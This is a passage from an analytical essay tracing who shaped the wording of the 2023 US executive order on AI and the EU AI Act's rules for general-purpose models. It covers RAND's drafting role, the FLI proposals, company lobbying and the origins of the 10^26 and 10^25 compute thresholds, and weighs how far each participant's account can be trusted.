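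*Frontier AI Regulation*, or a text based on it, therefore probably influenced the order's wording. The definition had some legal importance because it described the kind of model the reporting rules were meant to cover. In practice, the interim computing threshold determined which models developers had to report, so adding or removing an example in the definition would have made little immediate difference. The shared wording does not show whether officials had decided to require reports before they read the paper.

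The donors can claim only part of the credit for the paper. Anderljung worked at GovAI and CNAS, and Jess Whittlestone, another leading author, worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. The acknowledgements list 35 people who gave feedback and input, including Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who had announced Open Philanthropy's first grant to CSET. So some of Open Philanthropy's senior people had seen the argument, and perhaps improved it, before governments acted.

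But of the six people listed first on the paper for their larger contributions, two worked for OpenAI and one for Google DeepMind. Seven of the 24 authors were affiliated with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. These companies could have hired people to write something similar without a grant, and could have sent it to the White House themselves. A shared phrase cannot show whether it arrived through a think tank or a company, or whose views it represents, since the paper says that not every author endorsed everything in it.

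Officials adopted only part of the paper's programme. Anderljung and colleagues described three building blocks for regulation: processes for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and ways to make companies comply with the standards. The order told NIST to develop guidelines and required reports from developers. It did not give a regulator power to enforce safety standards or require a licence, although Anderljung and colleagues thought voluntary compliance was unlikely to be enough.

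### The companies' promises of July 2023

The order's clauses on testing have another plausible source. In July 2023, two months before Alstott's testimony, the White House brokered voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, which included internal and third-party testing. The aim was to secure their products against cyberattack and prevent misuse, according to an article by the journalist Dylan Matthews that Low (2023) reposted as *US, Other Nations Considering Regulating AI Like Atomic Energy, Weapons*. Officials who had obtained a promise to test could easily have decided to ask for the results.

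The order's wording fits this explanation. Until NIST issued its guidance, the order required companies to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on subjects such as biological weapons and software vulnerabilities. That makes more sense if the drafters expected companies to be testing already. It would have been an odd way to carry out Alstott's recommendation of independent assessments at fixed stages. The order was weaker than the companies' own promises in one respect, because it did not require third-party testing.

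A company, OpenAI, also helped to spread the idea of telling the government about powerful models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that there should be "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of capability, as Low also records. Altman's threshold was based on capability rather than computation, but a register of powerful models is similar to the reports that the order required. Matheny went further than the order, telling the Senate that the country needed a licensing regime.

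The commitments weaken the case that the testing clauses came from RAND, but they do not rule out the funded network as a source. White House officials negotiated the commitments with the companies, and either side could have drawn on earlier funded research about testing. By that summer, testing models for dangerous abilities had so many supporters that its inclusion in the order is very weak evidence of where officials got the idea.

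### The rest of the order

Almost all the clauses that resemble Alstott's recommendations are in section 4.2, on powerful models, computing clusters and cloud customers, and section 4.4(b), on gene synthesis. Together these sections make up roughly 11% of the order's text. Much of that text concerns foreign cloud customers and resellers, which Trump's 2021 order had already addressed. The core duties to report models and clusters take up only about 500 words.

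Length is a crude measure of importance. Those 500 words required the largest AI developers to hand over information, whereas most of the order directed federal agencies to write guidance, prepare reports or change their own practices. A donor worried about catastrophe might reasonably have cared more about this passage than about the rest of the order. Still, saying that RAND or its funders shaped "the order" exaggerates how much of it is in question.

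The Biden administration named several of its other sources in the order. It wrote that the section on equity and civil rights builds on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and a February 2023 order on racial equity. All three came from the government and predate *Frontier AI Regulation*. The order also required NIST to extend its risk framework to generative AI, and the Department of Homeland Security to use the framework in safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. Fist and colleagues had called the same framework a promising starting point for their proposed licensing standards, so here the funded researchers were following the government.

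Other sections of the order reflect the administration's wider politics. They call for collective bargaining, protection from excessive surveillance at work, action against dominant technology firms and an effort to attract foreign AI talent, none of which appears in Alstott's testimony.

The White House also had earlier advice to act without waiting for Congress. In April 2023, Conner recommended executive actions in *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. The administration could have built a long order on AI from that advice, the Blueprint, the NIST framework and the companies' commitments, without the proposals from RAND, CNAS or GovAI. It is less clear that such an order would have required developers to report models above a compute threshold.

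## Participants' accounts of how the US order was written

There are two main accounts of how the White House wrote the US order. In the first, RAND staff gave officials draft clauses on powerful models. In the second, which does not mention RAND, Biden's deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed led the work because he feared that AI would repeat the damage he blamed on social media.

The shared wording suggests that officials used some funded work, but it can't show how that work reached them or why they wanted an order. Participants can sometimes explain both. Their credibility depends on whether they were present, what they gain from being believed, and whether anything they say hurts their own case.

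### What RAND has said about its part

The first account is Brendan Bordelon's December 2023 article in Politico, which drew on the leaked recording of a RAND staff meeting and on unnamed sources. Cruz summarised it in his letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee published. Cruz wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted", a few days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped the White House draft it, but the remark became public through a leak. Politico also reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had provided "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on section 4, which contains the reporting rules.

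Matheny's remark is good evidence that RAND took part, because he ran the institute and was speaking to his own staff before anyone knew how the public would receive the order. But some of those staff had doubts about RAND's work on AI, which gave him a reason to make that work sound important. "Helped draft" could also mean anything from a few comments to whole clauses. The report of substantial drafts is more specific but harder to assess, because readers can't tell whether an unnamed source saw the drafts or only heard about them.

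An unnamed AI researcher told Politico that RAND would have been a "technical assistance operation" if it had only helped officials draft and carry out their own priorities, but that it had become an "influence operation" by being the first to recommend key provisions. The conservative site Liberty Nation quoted the remarks.

RAND has described its role in two ways. Its spokesperson told Politico that RAND had made initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. Two years later, according to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI* (2025), a spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that RAND researchers had provided expertise and analysis "in response to requests from policymakers". Both accounts could be true, since officials may have asked RAND what it would recommend.

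The 2023 answer is more useful because RAND was trying to play down its role and still conceded that it had made the first suggestion on some points. By 2025 Trump had revoked the order, and RAND was telling Fox News how much of its analysis dealt with key parts of his AI plan. It had good reason to present itself as an institute that only answers questions, but it still confirmed that its researchers had informed the order. That confirmation is more credible than the denial about Matheny. The denial may be accurate if it means that he wrote none of the text himself. It does not contradict the recording, in which he was describing RAND's work.

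Fox News also quoted a 2017 speech that Matheny, then at IARPA, gave to an effective altruism forum. He said that people in "fairly junior positions" in government could "wield incredible influence", and that outside contractors and think tanks could influence government too. The speech shows that Matheny saw think tanks as a route to influence six years before the order. It is weaker evidence that the route works, because he was encouraging his audience to take such jobs.

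Most of the later coverage of RAND's role repeats Bordelon's article, so it adds little evidence. The claim has also become stronger with repetition. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) describes RAND as "drafting the final documents", which goes further than RAND's own statements and even Cruz's hostile summary. Dated drafts of the order would be better evidence than all of these statements combined.

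### Reed's account

Politico Magazine's profile of Reed, *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, came out in the week Biden signed the order. Biden and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, had put Reed in charge of the administration's AI strategy. Reed, a veteran of the Clinton and Obama White Houses, had come to distrust the technology industry. After leaving government he advised Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology, and in 2018 he helped write California's privacy law. Tim Wu, who advised Biden on competition, recalled that at their first meeting in early 2021 Reed wrote a list of technology problems on a card, with AI as the last item.

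In the spring of 2023 Reed invited Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology to the White House. They told him that new AI tools would soon be able to exploit holes in computer code instantly and imitate a voice after hearing three seconds of speech. Harris said society had already lost its first battle with AI, over social media. Reed said the meeting strengthened his belief that generative AI would shake the foundations of American life, above all by making it hard to tell what is real. He said voice cloning kept him up at night. The White House worried about home-made biological weapons, he added, but "we're just as worried about what scammers can do".

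Reed was in a position to know. He chaired an AI meeting in the Roosevelt Room, scheduled three times a week, whose regular attendees included the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the heads of the National Economic Council and OSTP. He also had something to gain, because the profile presented him as the man bringing the technology industry under control. But his motive predated the order. In a 2020 essay, he and a co-writer attacked social media companies and called for the repeal of the law that shields them from liability for users' posts. He has since returned to Common Sense Media to lead its AI work, according to the organisation's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*, so he still has a professional interest in the harms he emphasised.

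It is less clear how much Harris and his colleagues changed Reed's mind. Reed had helped to set up their centre in 2018, so he probably knew roughly what they would tell him, and the meeting "hardened" a belief he already held. The selection problem therefore applies to this advocacy group as it does to a think tank. The profile does not name the centre's funders, so we can't tell from it whether outside donors also influenced Reed's part in the order.

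Reed's concerns explain some clauses much better than others. They fit the order's provisions on labelling AI-generated content. Those provisions are also in section 4, so RAND's work on "section 4" need not have covered all of it. Reed's concerns do not explain why developers should report who owns model weights or how large their computing clusters are. A fear of scams is also not an obvious reason to set the main threshold at 10^26 operations, since a much smaller model can clone a voice.

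### The White House process in 2023

Officials and journalists agree that ChatGPT made AI urgent for the White House. Arati Prabhakar, the director of OSTP, demonstrated it to Biden in March, according to a WIRED interview with her excerpted by the newsletter Ben's Bites. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) describes a ChatGPT demonstration for Biden in April, when he also saw fake videos of himself. The two accounts may describe the same event and differ only on the date.

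Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that Biden had said he could not tell that such a video was fake, and had called the experience "catalyzing". This supports Reed's story because Buchanan's background was in national security rather than in campaigns about social media.

In May the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic came to the White House, where officials gave them a month to suggest rules for their industry. Reed led the work with the companies, according to Mashable's *Kids and AI* (2025), and that work produced the voluntary commitments of July. Buchanan later said the order built on those commitments by using the Defense Production Act to make sure companies actually ran the tests.

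The profile of Reed mentions two details relevant to the clauses about powerful models. At a cabinet meeting that summer, members tried out ChatGPT, and one of them asked whether it could make a bioweapon, which it couldn't. Biden also told his cabinet to study a range of questions, including how to classify the power of new AI models. So senior officials were already thinking about biological weapons and wanted a way to classify models by power. The compute threshold gave them one. RAND or another group of specialists could have supplied that answer without having raised the question, although they may have helped to raise it earlier in private.

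The staff were also in a hurry. Buchanan recalled that Zients and others said very early on that they could not work at "typical government speed". A White House official told Landers and Barr that Biden had instructed his advisers to take the time they needed, but in the same article Zients said that Biden had directed his team to move fast. Zients's version is easier to believe, because the order came out about a year after ChatGPT and required more than 100 actions. A small staff with a deadline would have had more reason to use text that outside experts had already written.

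Several other people have received credit for the order. TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024) and The Washington Times (2024) each include one such claim, and Landers and Barr include two.

| Person credited | Claim | Who made it | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | He helped draft the policy, and his advice was "critical" | Aides made the first claim and Zients the second | Obama's aides gain if he looks important, and it costs Zients little to thank a former president |
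| Joe Biden | He took part at every turn in the drafting | A White House official | Officials usually credit the president they work for |
| Arati Prabhakar | The order "might not have happened" without her | TIME, in its list of the 100 most influential people in AI | A list of influential people encourages large claims |
| Elizabeth Kelly | She was a "driving force" behind the order | Reed, when the administration chose her to run the US AI Safety Institute | He was praising a new appointee |

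These claims are compatible, but they can't all be taken at face value. "Helped draft", for instance, seems to have meant something different for Obama than for RAND. The activities Obama's aides described to Landers and Barr were mostly conversations with Biden, company leaders, academics and members of Congress. If Politico was right about RAND's written drafts, RAND contributed more directly to the text than Obama, who received far more public credit for it.

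TIME's claim about Prabhakar is the only one in the table that explicitly makes the order depend on one person, and she did not make it herself. TIME also wrote that her work "really started after the order was issued". The chatbot she showed Biden was already famous, so someone else could have shown it to him. Reed's praise for Kelly deserves slightly more weight, because he was giving a colleague some of the credit that his own profile had given him. Kelly came from the National Economic Council, where she had worked on financial regulation and technology policy.

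### Different motives inside the White House

Buchanan's account is especially important because he had come to the White House from CSET. In his June 2024 interview he discussed the order at length without mentioning RAND. That omission is very weak evidence about RAND's role, because his host did not ask about it and an official has little reason to bring up a think tank whose role had already caused controversy.

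After leaving government, Buchanan described the purpose of the administration's work in terms closer to the donors' concerns. In an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, he said that "we were building a foundation for something that was coming" after Biden's term. A.G.I., or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things a person can. In 2023 Reed had talked mainly about fraud and trust. Buchanan's remark suggests that at least one official close to the drafting was also preparing for much more powerful systems. He was speaking in hindsight, though, and calling a limited set of rules a foundation makes it look more far-sighted.

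Prabhakar described a wider set of motives in E&E News' *Her job*, saying that once officials started working on AI they had to deal with safety and security, discrimination, privacy, civil liberties and jobs. This matches the order's contents better than any explanation based on a single fear. Reed made a similar point in 2023, when he said that his job was to lose sleep over both present and future harms. Pirate Wires doubted that everyone writing Biden's AI policy shared the same priorities. So many officials were involved that no participant could have seen everything, and their honest recollections of how the order was written could differ.

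### How both accounts can be true

None of these people, including RAND's critics, has said that RAND persuaded Biden to issue an order. Cruz accused RAND of an "outsized role" in the drafting. Biden, Zients, Reed and other senior officials seem to have made the decision to act, in response to ChatGPT and because they could see that Congress was moving slowly. According to Reed's profile, the failure of a comprehensive privacy bill in 2022 had shifted the initiative on technology policy to the White House. RAND could have supplied text for a few clauses after these officials had decided to write an order.

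RAND almost certainly gave officials advice about the order, because Matheny told his staff so and RAND has twice confirmed it in public while playing down its role. The advice probably included written drafts, but how much of RAND's wording survived is unknown. The order weakened or dropped most of what Alstott recommended to Congress. If he drafted parts of section 4, he may have written them with the president's narrower legal powers in mind, or officials may have cut the rest. The differences between his testimony and the order are therefore weaker evidence against RAND's involvement than they would be if he had only sent in proposals from outside.

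The order might have looked much the same without RAND's drafts. The Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security were leading the work on national security recommendations, and the White House had proposals from GovAI and CNAS. Officials could have turned to GovAI and CNAS instead, or the departments' own staff could have written the clauses. Only the second possibility would mean that the order did not depend on the funded network. The participants have not said which was more likely, and they may not know.

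Their accounts also leave out who paid for RAND's help. Matheny could have paid the staff who advised the White House from Open Philanthropy gifts that he could spend at his discretion. But RAND said that policymakers requested the analysis, so a government contract could also have paid for some of it. Bordelon told Schreckinger that it was not necessarily uncommon for Matheny and Alstott to go straight from the White House to a think tank still closely involved in federal AI policy. He was more concerned about their links to effective altruism and about Open Philanthropy's money. Neither the recording nor RAND's public replies can show whether that money paid for the advice, but RAND's budget records for the work could.

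## Comparing drafts: general-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act went through a series of dated drafts, many of them now public, whereas the White House wrote its order in private. We can therefore check whether a funded group's proposal came before or after the official text it resembles. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has the longest record of proposals. If its work in Brussels mattered, much of the credit belongs to its donor Vitalik Buterin rather than to Open Philanthropy.

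EU laws start with a proposal from the European Commission. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament each adopt a position on it. The three institutions then negotiate the final text in meetings called trilogues. The Council's presidency passes to a different country every six months, and that country writes the Council's compromise drafts.

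| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI | What FLI had already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No specific rules | Commented on the Commission's earlier white paper |
| November 2021 | Slovenian draft, Article 52a | Exempt unless someone puts it to a regulated use | Argued against leaving it out |
| May 2022 | French draft, Articles 4a to 4c | Some duties for systems that could have high-risk uses | Proposed its own Articles 4a to 4c |
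| December 2022 | Council position | Covered, with the detailed duties left for later | Published a letter from ten civil-society groups |
| June 2023 | Parliament position, Article 28b | Detailed duties for "foundation models" | Lobbied members of Parliament and their staff |
| December 2023 | Political agreement, later Articles 51 to 55 | Basic duties for most models, extra duties for the most powerful | Asked for one set of strict duties for all |

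FLI had said something relevant before each of these texts, so it passes the timing test every time. This is weak evidence, because a group that campaigns continuously for three years would almost always pass. The wording and the alternatives are more informative.

### How general-purpose AI entered the Act

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 sorted AI systems by intended purpose and put the heaviest duties on those with "high-risk" purposes. A system that could do many things had no obvious place in this scheme. The Slovenian presidency proposed a solution on 29 November 2021. According to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), a new Article 52a would keep general-purpose systems outside the Act unless someone used them for a high-risk application. A firm that built one into a hiring tool would then be responsible for that tool.

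The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had published its first position paper almost four months earlier, on 4 August, according to its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021). It had also warned in Wired that leaving out general systems would let "increasingly transformative technologies" escape scrutiny. The Slovenian presidency did the opposite of what FLI wanted.

Tegmark made the argument at a European Parliament hearing on 21 March 2022. *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reports that Tegmark asked for general-purpose systems to meet the proposal's Article 15 requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley centre that Good Ventures funded, told the same hearing that many AI researchers found the exemption puzzling.

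Other speakers agreed with them. Catelijne Muller, the president of ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, compared general-purpose AI to a chemical, whose maker can be liable without knowing what customers will use it for. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies said the Act assumed one system, one risk and one user. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, wanted "as few exclusions as possible". This account comes from FLI's own newsletter, and it is more believable because it shares the credit with others.

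ALLAI had also published the argument that if the law exempted the developers of general-purpose systems, who were mostly American, the small European firms building on those systems would have to do all the compliance work. This was probably the most effective economic argument in Brussels, and FLI's papers cite ALLAI for it. They also credit Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, with an earlier version of their recommendation to define and cover general-purpose systems. So FLI was not the only group asking for coverage in early 2022, and some of its case came from others.

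On 13 May 2022 the French presidency reversed the Slovenian position. Its draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), replaced Article 52a with three new articles, 4a to 4c.

### FLI's Articles 4a to 4c

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) drafted its own Articles 4a, 4b and 4c. They appear in nearly identical form in *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act*, dated March 2022, and *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, dated May 2022. The French presidency's later text uses the same three article numbers, but its contents are much less similar to FLI's, so the shared numbering is weaker evidence of copying than it might seem.

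| Subject | FLI's articles | French articles |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All general-purpose systems | Only those that could have high-risk uses, and none from small or medium-sized companies |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Required | Required |
| Other duties for high-risk AI | "To the fullest extent possible" | Most of them, including risk management, data quality and documentation |
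| Who checks compliance | An independent body | The company itself |
| Purpose of Article 4c | Says when a firm that adapts a system also counts as a provider | Exempts providers that rule out high-risk uses in good faith |

The French text includes the requirement Tegmark asked for at the hearing. But that requirement was already one of the Act's standard duties for high-risk AI, so anyone extending those duties to general-purpose systems would probably have included it. The French draft was firmer than FLI's on some points, but it also exempted providers who disclaimed high-risk uses, a large gap that FLI had not proposed.

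The article numbers are also poor evidence of copying. FLI wrote in its May paper that the French presidency was "considering moving the article to 4a", so it knew of the French plan and treated the number as France's idea. If FLI had suggested the number, it would have had good reason to say so. The date of the March paper is also inconclusive, because the version on FLI's website is the second, from August 2022, and FLI may have revised the articles in between.

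FLI clearly borrowed from the Slovenian draft. That draft described general-purpose systems with a list of functions: image and speech recognition, audio and video generation, pattern detection, question answering and translation. FLI's definition and the French one both repeat the list. FLI's Article 4c also reuses the Slovenian wording on when a company that adapts a system becomes responsible for it, but changes "the provider" to "one of the providers" so that the original developer would stay responsible too.

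FLI was thus proposing amendments to the Slovenian draft while the French presidency was rewriting it. FLI's paper came before the French text but did not visibly lead to it.

FLI presented the outcome as a success in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022), under the headline "France backs major FLI position". The newsletter also mentioned that FLI had just held a workshop on general-purpose AI for parliamentary assistants. If FLI influenced the French draft, it more plausibly did so through member states than through this workshop, because the assistants worked for Parliament and the draft came from the Council. According to FLI's May paper, several member states had commented on Article 52a, and a progress report by the Council of the EU (2022) shows that the French presidency used governments' written suggestions when it drafted other articles. If one of those governments passed on FLI's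 ideas, they should appear in its comments on Article 52a.

### Company lobbying and the Council's position

The French draft alarmed technology companies. In an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, Wang (2025) reconstructs their lobbying from meeting records, position papers and successive drafts. In July 2022 Google told the Commission that some high-risk requirements would be difficult or impossible for general-purpose systems to meet. Google wanted the Act to cover only systems intended for high-risk uses. The US government made a similar case in an informal paper that October. In November, 23 companies and research organisations, including Microsoft, asked the Czech presidency to drop the separate chapter on general-purpose AI.

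Ten civil-society groups argued the opposite in a letter that FLI published that October, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022). They wanted developers to have duties before release. The signatories included European Digital Rights, Access Now and Bits of Freedom, which campaign on privacy and civil liberties, so FLI had allies whose main concern was not catastrophe.

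By then the Czech presidency had found its compromise. A draft from late September kept general-purpose AI in the Act but left the Commission to set the detailed duties after the law took effect. The letter came too late to cause this, although it may have helped to stop governments from retreating further. The member states adopted the Council's position unanimously in December, as *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) notes. The companies had won a delay, and the text kept the French exception for providers who ruled out high-risk uses, but it did not exempt general-purpose AI as a whole.

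OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, five days after the Council circulated the text it later adopted. The release therefore can't be why the Council decided to cover general-purpose AI.

### ChatGPT and Parliament's foundation models

ChatGPT had a bigger effect on Parliament, which had yet to adopt its position. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023 and that its popularity surprised EU legislators. As late as December 2022, Parliament's negotiators had taken general-purpose AI out of the high-risk category and postponed a decision on it. In February 2023 they suggested treating systems that write text without human oversight as high-risk.

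Lobbying peaked in March, when Wang counts 67 meetings between members of Parliament and outside groups. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. Civil-society groups had about a tenth of the meetings. In May OpenAI argued in a paper sent to the Commission that general-purpose AI was mostly low-risk. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said the company might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but withdrew the remark two days later after angry replies from EU politicians.

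In April a different group of experts asked Parliament in a policy brief to regulate general-purpose AI. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute led the brief with Alex Hanna and Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute, Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation and two academics. More than 50 people and organisations signed it. The brief was about harms these models had already caused and large companies that profited from their models while leaving the responsibility to smaller customers. The signatories wanted rules at the development stage, where companies choose their data and designs, because later users could not fix every problem. They also wanted to stop developers from escaping responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.

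FLI wanted many of the things the brief recommended, so a rule that matches FLI's proposals often matches the brief as well. But on testing, FLI wanted an independent body to assess general-purpose systems, whereas the brief warned that narrow evaluation methods could become a box-ticking exercise.

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June. Its Article 28b applied to "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Providers would have to show through testing and analysis that they had identified and reduced risks. They would also have to check their training data and write extensive documentation. Developers of models that generate text or images would have to disclose their use of copyrighted material. As the April brief had asked, Parliament left out the Council's exception for providers who ruled out high-risk uses.

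FLI's early and persistent campaign probably helped make coverage of general-purpose AI a respectable position in 2022. It is much harder to argue that the Act would have left these models out without FLI. ALLAI, Voss and the rights groups wanted coverage for their own reasons. Even if the French presidency had kept the Slovenian exemption, ChatGPT would probably have forced Parliament to reopen the question within a year. FLI therefore most likely sped up coverage modestly, which gave the negotiators a head start when ChatGPT arrived.

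### The dispute of November 2023

The trilogues nearly broke down over foundation models. In October the Spanish presidency suggested stricter rules for the most capable ones. At a Council working group on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and ten days later they issued a joint paper recommending codes of conduct instead.

Wang attributes this resistance largely to two European start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral was a few months old, but its shareholder and public affairs chief, Cédric O, had been France's minister for digital affairs. Aleph Alpha met members of the German government 12 times between June and November. Its founder also attended a cabinet retreat in August, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2024).

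The larger companies had plenty of access too. Corporate Europe Observatory calculated that corporate interests accounted for 66% of the meetings members of Parliament held on the Act in 2023, and 86% of those held by senior Commission officials. Meta sent governments 134 pages of proposed changes. Any funded group that wanted strict rules was competing with this lobbying.

A group of AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November that a weakened or failed Act would be a "historic failure", as Verfassungsblog (2023) reported. France, Germany and Italy still did not support the Spanish compromise just before the member states' ambassadors met on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. Negotiators reached an agreement on 8 December after a session of about 36 hours. The agreement included binding duties, so the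 three governments lost on their main demand. But the duties for most models were much lighter than Parliament had wanted, and open-source models got exemptions.

### Who proposed the two tiers

The final Act has a lower tier for general-purpose models in general and an upper tier for those with "systemic risk". Parliament's June text had already separated foundation models from other general-purpose AI, but FLI opposed that division. In the July *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) backed the Council's approach of keeping general-purpose AI in a single class. They feared that companies would stop letting European firms build on their models to avoid the stricter class. On their reading, Anthropic's Claude might escape that class because Anthropic sold it only as a finished product.

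The companies were more enthusiastic about tiers. Wang reports that in September Google wanted to limit the rules to the most capable foundation models in high-risk settings, though in October it complained that the concepts behind tiers and thresholds were unclear. On 13 October Microsoft suggested using computation to separate ordinary foundation models from "advanced" ones. The Spanish presidency introduced a class of highly capable foundation models only four days later, so both probably drew on discussions already under way.

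In July, FLI did not ask for the final arrangement, but its objection was to dividing models by how companies sold them, and it may have minded a division based on danger less. Its paper also referred to "systemic risks to society as a whole" five months before the negotiators agreed on their upper tier. This is very weak evidence that FLI influenced the tier's name, because the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 had already used "systemic risks" for the dangers of very large online platforms.

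Funded ideas could have reached Brussels less directly. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which came out in July 2023 and probably influenced the wording of the US order, had co-authors from GovAI and Microsoft, so a company's proposal could also have drawn on funded research. Tracing this influence would also require comparing what other funded groups, such as The Future Society, sent the negotiators before the Spanish draft of 17 October. Judging by the dates given here, Parliament, the companies and the Spanish presidency are more likely sources of the two tiers than FLI.

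### The origin of the 10^25 threshold

The compute threshold entered the draft very late. Before the fourth trilogue, in October, a note from the Council of the EU described possible "landing zones" on foundation models but contained no draft text. According to Wang, a compromise text of 20 November then defined "high-impact" models with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the negotiators lowered it to 10^25 in the final trilogue. Wang mistakenly calls these figures operations per second; the Act counts the total computation used in training.

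Wang credits the November text to the Commission and Parliament together. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, marks its changes against a "Commission compromise proposal", so the Commission probably did much of the drafting.

The US order had used 10^26 three weeks before the November text and is the obvious source of the Commission's number. If so, any funded influence on the American threshold would have carried over to the EU text. But the Act left out the order's separate threshold for models trained on biological data. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concludes that the biology model ESM3 doesn't seem to qualify for the Act's upper tier, despite concerns that it could help people develop biological weapons. A group mainly worried about engineered pandemics is unlikely to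 have designed the rule this way.

The cut to 10^25 is harder to trace. By Wang's account, GPT-4 was the only existing model above the new threshold. A negotiator who wanted the upper tier to contain at least one existing model would have had to go below 10^26, and 10^25 was the next power of ten down. Parliament's side had an obvious motive to ask for this and would not have needed a think tank to suggest it. But funded researchers were among the few people who published estimates of training computation, so they could have supplied the figures behind the choice.

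Wang does not say who proposed 10^25 or what reasons they gave. Microsoft had suggested a compute threshold in October, but Wang gives no figure for it. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) calls trilogues the "secretive stages" of EU lawmaking, and only a few trilogue working papers have become public. Drafts from between 20 November and 8 December might show where the number came from. Until someone finds them, a claim that a funded group gave the EU its threshold is a guess.

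*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that under Article 51, exceeding the training compute threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. Providers can contest that presumption, and the Commission can classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk if they are capable enough.

### The final duties

We can compare the duties in Articles 53 and 55 with what Brakel and Uuk had asked for five months earlier.

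| FLI's request, July 2023 | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Treat foundation models and generative AI as general-purpose AI | A single legal category, with two tiers | Mostly adopted |
| Apply Parliament's foundation-model duties to all general-purpose AI | Documentation for most models, but testing and risk reduction only in the upper tier | Weakened |
| Independent assessment before release | No such requirement | Absent |
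| Checks on customers throughout a system's life | No such duty | Absent |
| Put the duties in the Act instead of leaving them to later Commission rules | The main duties are in the Act | Adopted |
| A new EU agency, called the AI Office | An AI Office inside the Commission | Weakened |

FLI did worst on independent assessment and customer checks, the parts of its programme that would have constrained companies most. Its successes mostly have other explanations. The Council had used the term "general-purpose AI" since 2021, so it needed no outside advice to return to it at the end. Parliament had already put detailed duties in the Act itself. According to a late note from the Council of the EU, the reason for an AI Office was that the Council's presidency thought rules for these models would need central enforcement.

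The closest match in wording is the word "distinct". Parliament's June text defined a foundation model as one that people could adapt to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". Brakel and Uuk changed "distinctive" to "distinct", which they called "crucial to capturing only the most disruptive systems". The final definition of a general-purpose AI model has "a wide range of distinct tasks". The negotiators may have taken the change from FLI, but a competent editor would have made the same correction without FLI's suggestion.

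Article 55 contains the duties closest to the donors' concerns: testing, risk reduction and incident reporting for models with systemic risk. It also requires providers to keep these models secure, as *Regulatory Markets* (2023) notes. Parliament's June text already required testing and risk reduction, and FLI praised it for this in July. FLI was therefore supporting duties already in the text, although its earlier lobbying of members may have helped put them there. The American companies' voluntary commitments and the US order, both from 2023, were another obvious model for the tests.

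The lighter duties owe more to the industry. Wang says Microsoft accepted documentation duties in October while opposing a public summary of copyrighted training data. The joint paper from France, Germany and Italy suggested "model cards", short public descriptions of a model, and the November compromise included them. For the few most powerful models, FLI got a weaker form of the duties it wanted, without the outside check it considered essential. FLI plausibly contributed to this result, but the drafts don't show that any particular clause came from it.

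### Academic studies of the December shift

Wang set out to explain why EU lawmakers resisted the big American companies until June 2023 and then conceded so much in December. The thesis tests three explanations, all about Mistral and Aleph Alpha: the two companies may have had privileged access to their own governments, used different arguments from the Americans, or seemed more trustworthy as sources of technical information. It divides the period from June 2022 to December 2023 into three stages and combines process tracing with congruence analysis, which compares each explanation's predictions with what happened.

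Wang rejects the second explanation, because large and small companies alike argued that strict rules would hurt European competitiveness. The evidence for privileged access is stronger. The two start-ups had lobbied little before June 2023, but then met senior politicians repeatedly, and their governments took up similar positions within months. Wang also favours the third explanation but admits the evidence is indirect, since nobody has interviewed the officials about whom they trusted.

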